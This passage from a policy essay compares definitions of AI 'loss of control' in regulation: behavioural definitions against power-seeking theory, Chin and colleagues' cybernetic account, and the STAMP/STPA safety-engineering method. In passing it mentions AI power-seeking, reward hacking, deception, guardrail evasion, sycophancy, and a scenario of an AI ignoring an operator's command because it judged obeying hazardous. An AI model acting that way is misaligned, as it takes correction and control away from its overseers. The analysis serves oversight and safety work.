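The case for dropping the theory from definitions is mainly practical. A regulator can check whether a shutdown command worked, but nobody can yet observe a model's final goal, and a company could dispute any claim about it. A definition based on behaviour can also be used before philosophers settle whether power is a convergent goal. And it applies whatever the cause of the failure. Patients are in danger if a hospital cannot switch off a faulty system, even if the cause is a software bug.

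The strongest objection to a behavioural definition is that it does not explain why the risk should grow with capability. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and never loses control of it. If the runs are independent and typical of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of losing control is below about 0.3%. That is good evidence about this model on similar tasks. The theory gives a reason not to extend it to the next model, because a more capable agent can find more ways to gain resources and may have had the incentive all along. A regulator who has only the behavioural definition has no stated reason to doubt that the low rate will hold for the next model.

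The laws assume that risk rises with capability, but only in their rules on scope, such as SB 53's training threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that their training mistakenly rewards. This evidence can partly substitute for the theory because it gives a reason for concern that does not depend on convergence, but it covers only failures that begin with flawed feedback.

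Uuk and colleagues argue that the weak evidence they found does not disconfirm the theory, partly because the predicted behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than any tested so far. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to use in law. If no current test can count against a prediction, the prediction can justify requiring companies to keep looking for the behaviour, but it is a poor basis for penalising them.

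The other common objection is that behavioural definitions count trivial failures. An AI policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that loss of control is "poorly defined to date" and covers a "very wide spectrum", and that a chatbot getting around a guardrail technically qualifies. Company policies cover an equally wide range. According to Chin and colleagues, xAI's 2025 policy measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because it might worsen loss of control. Stix and colleagues fear that "crying wolf" over small failures will make people sceptical of serious ones.

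But the inclusion of trivial failures has more to do with a different change in meaning. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the foundational literature treated loss of control as a threshold with existential consequences, whereas they treat it as a matter of degree. If loss of control has degrees, small failures can count as minor cases of it. A definition can still exclude them without relying on the theory, as the 2026 Report's does.

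On balance, drafters were right to leave the theory out of operative definitions, but they should have kept it in the explanatory parts. One more sentence in SB 53's opening findings could have explained why the absence of incidents with weaker models gives only limited reassurance about stronger ones, without giving companies anything new to dispute in court.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

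Some researchers would rather redefine the concept from scratch than refine it. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* is based on a 2026 conference talk by someone who modelled loss-of-control risk at the UK's AI Security Institute. It calls loss of control "slippery", hard to analyse and to communicate, and recommends treating safety as a property of whole systems.

Chin and colleagues object that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does. On their account, a person or group in control needs four things:

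- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose own goals fit the overall goal well enough.

People can lose control through a failure in any of these, even if no AI system gains it. Chin and colleagues give the example of the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna slowed its hiring, service on unusual cases got worse, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far. They class this as a loss of requisite variety. The assistant had not disobeyed anyone, and Klarna could have switched it off at any time.

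This definition is closer to the theory than it looks, because control in Chin's sense is much the same quantity as power in the theorems, measured for people instead of the AI system. It makes gradual disempowerment easy to describe as a decline in what people can achieve. An assessor who uses it must also specify who lost control, and of what. In the Hugging Face hack, both companies lost control of something, since OpenAI failed to keep a test contained and Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out.

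Chin and colleagues' definition would not work as a legal test. They accept that, under it, people lose control when they miss trains and governments lose control when they lose elections. They also let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so a company could avoid a loss of control by setting a lower goal. The definition is better suited to an investigation after an incident, when the people involved can say what they were trying to do.

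### Control as staying within safety constraints

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from safety engineering. STAMP is a model of how accidents happen, and STPA is the hazard analysis method that goes with it. Engineers in safety-critical industries have used both for decades. In STAMP, a controller keeps a process within set limits, called safety constraints, and has lost control when the process goes outside them.

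The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, including who gives commands and what information comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. An operator might fail to send a stop command, send one when it does harm, send it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
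4. Work out what could cause each of these.

Instrumental goals are part of the fourth step. Barrett and colleagues list them among the characteristics of an AI system that can lead to a loss of control, along with agency, deception, situational awareness and changes to the model over time. But many of their scenarios can happen without power-seeking. Operators may refuse to switch off a system because their business depends on it, or relax a safeguard after luck has prevented incidents for a while. They may also trust a weak model with a job it cannot do.

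In these terms, SB 53's injury condition ignores a hazard until it becomes a loss.

Barrett and colleagues' definition of loss of control excludes one of their own loss scenarios. In that scenario, an AI system understands its operators' aims better than they do and ignores a command because obeying would put the system in a hazardous state. The system stays within its constraints by disobeying, so under their definition nobody has lost control. Under the EU Code, an assessor would at least have to ask whether people could still reliably direct the system.

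Barrett and colleagues applied the method only to an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats, and did not compare it with other methods. Their analysis covers only systems in operation and leaves out interactions between AI agents, so an assessor would have to extend it in both respects to cover the Hugging Face hack. Barrett and colleagues do not try to address alignment, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI at or above human level.

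For a compliance lead, it is still the more useful of the two proposals. A company can write a constraint in advance, such as "the agent stops within five seconds of a command, in at least 999 of 1,000 trials", and then test it. The constraint would supply a figure for "reliably", which the Code leaves out. But a company that set itself lenient constraints would record fewer losses of control, so someone outside the company would have to review the constraints.
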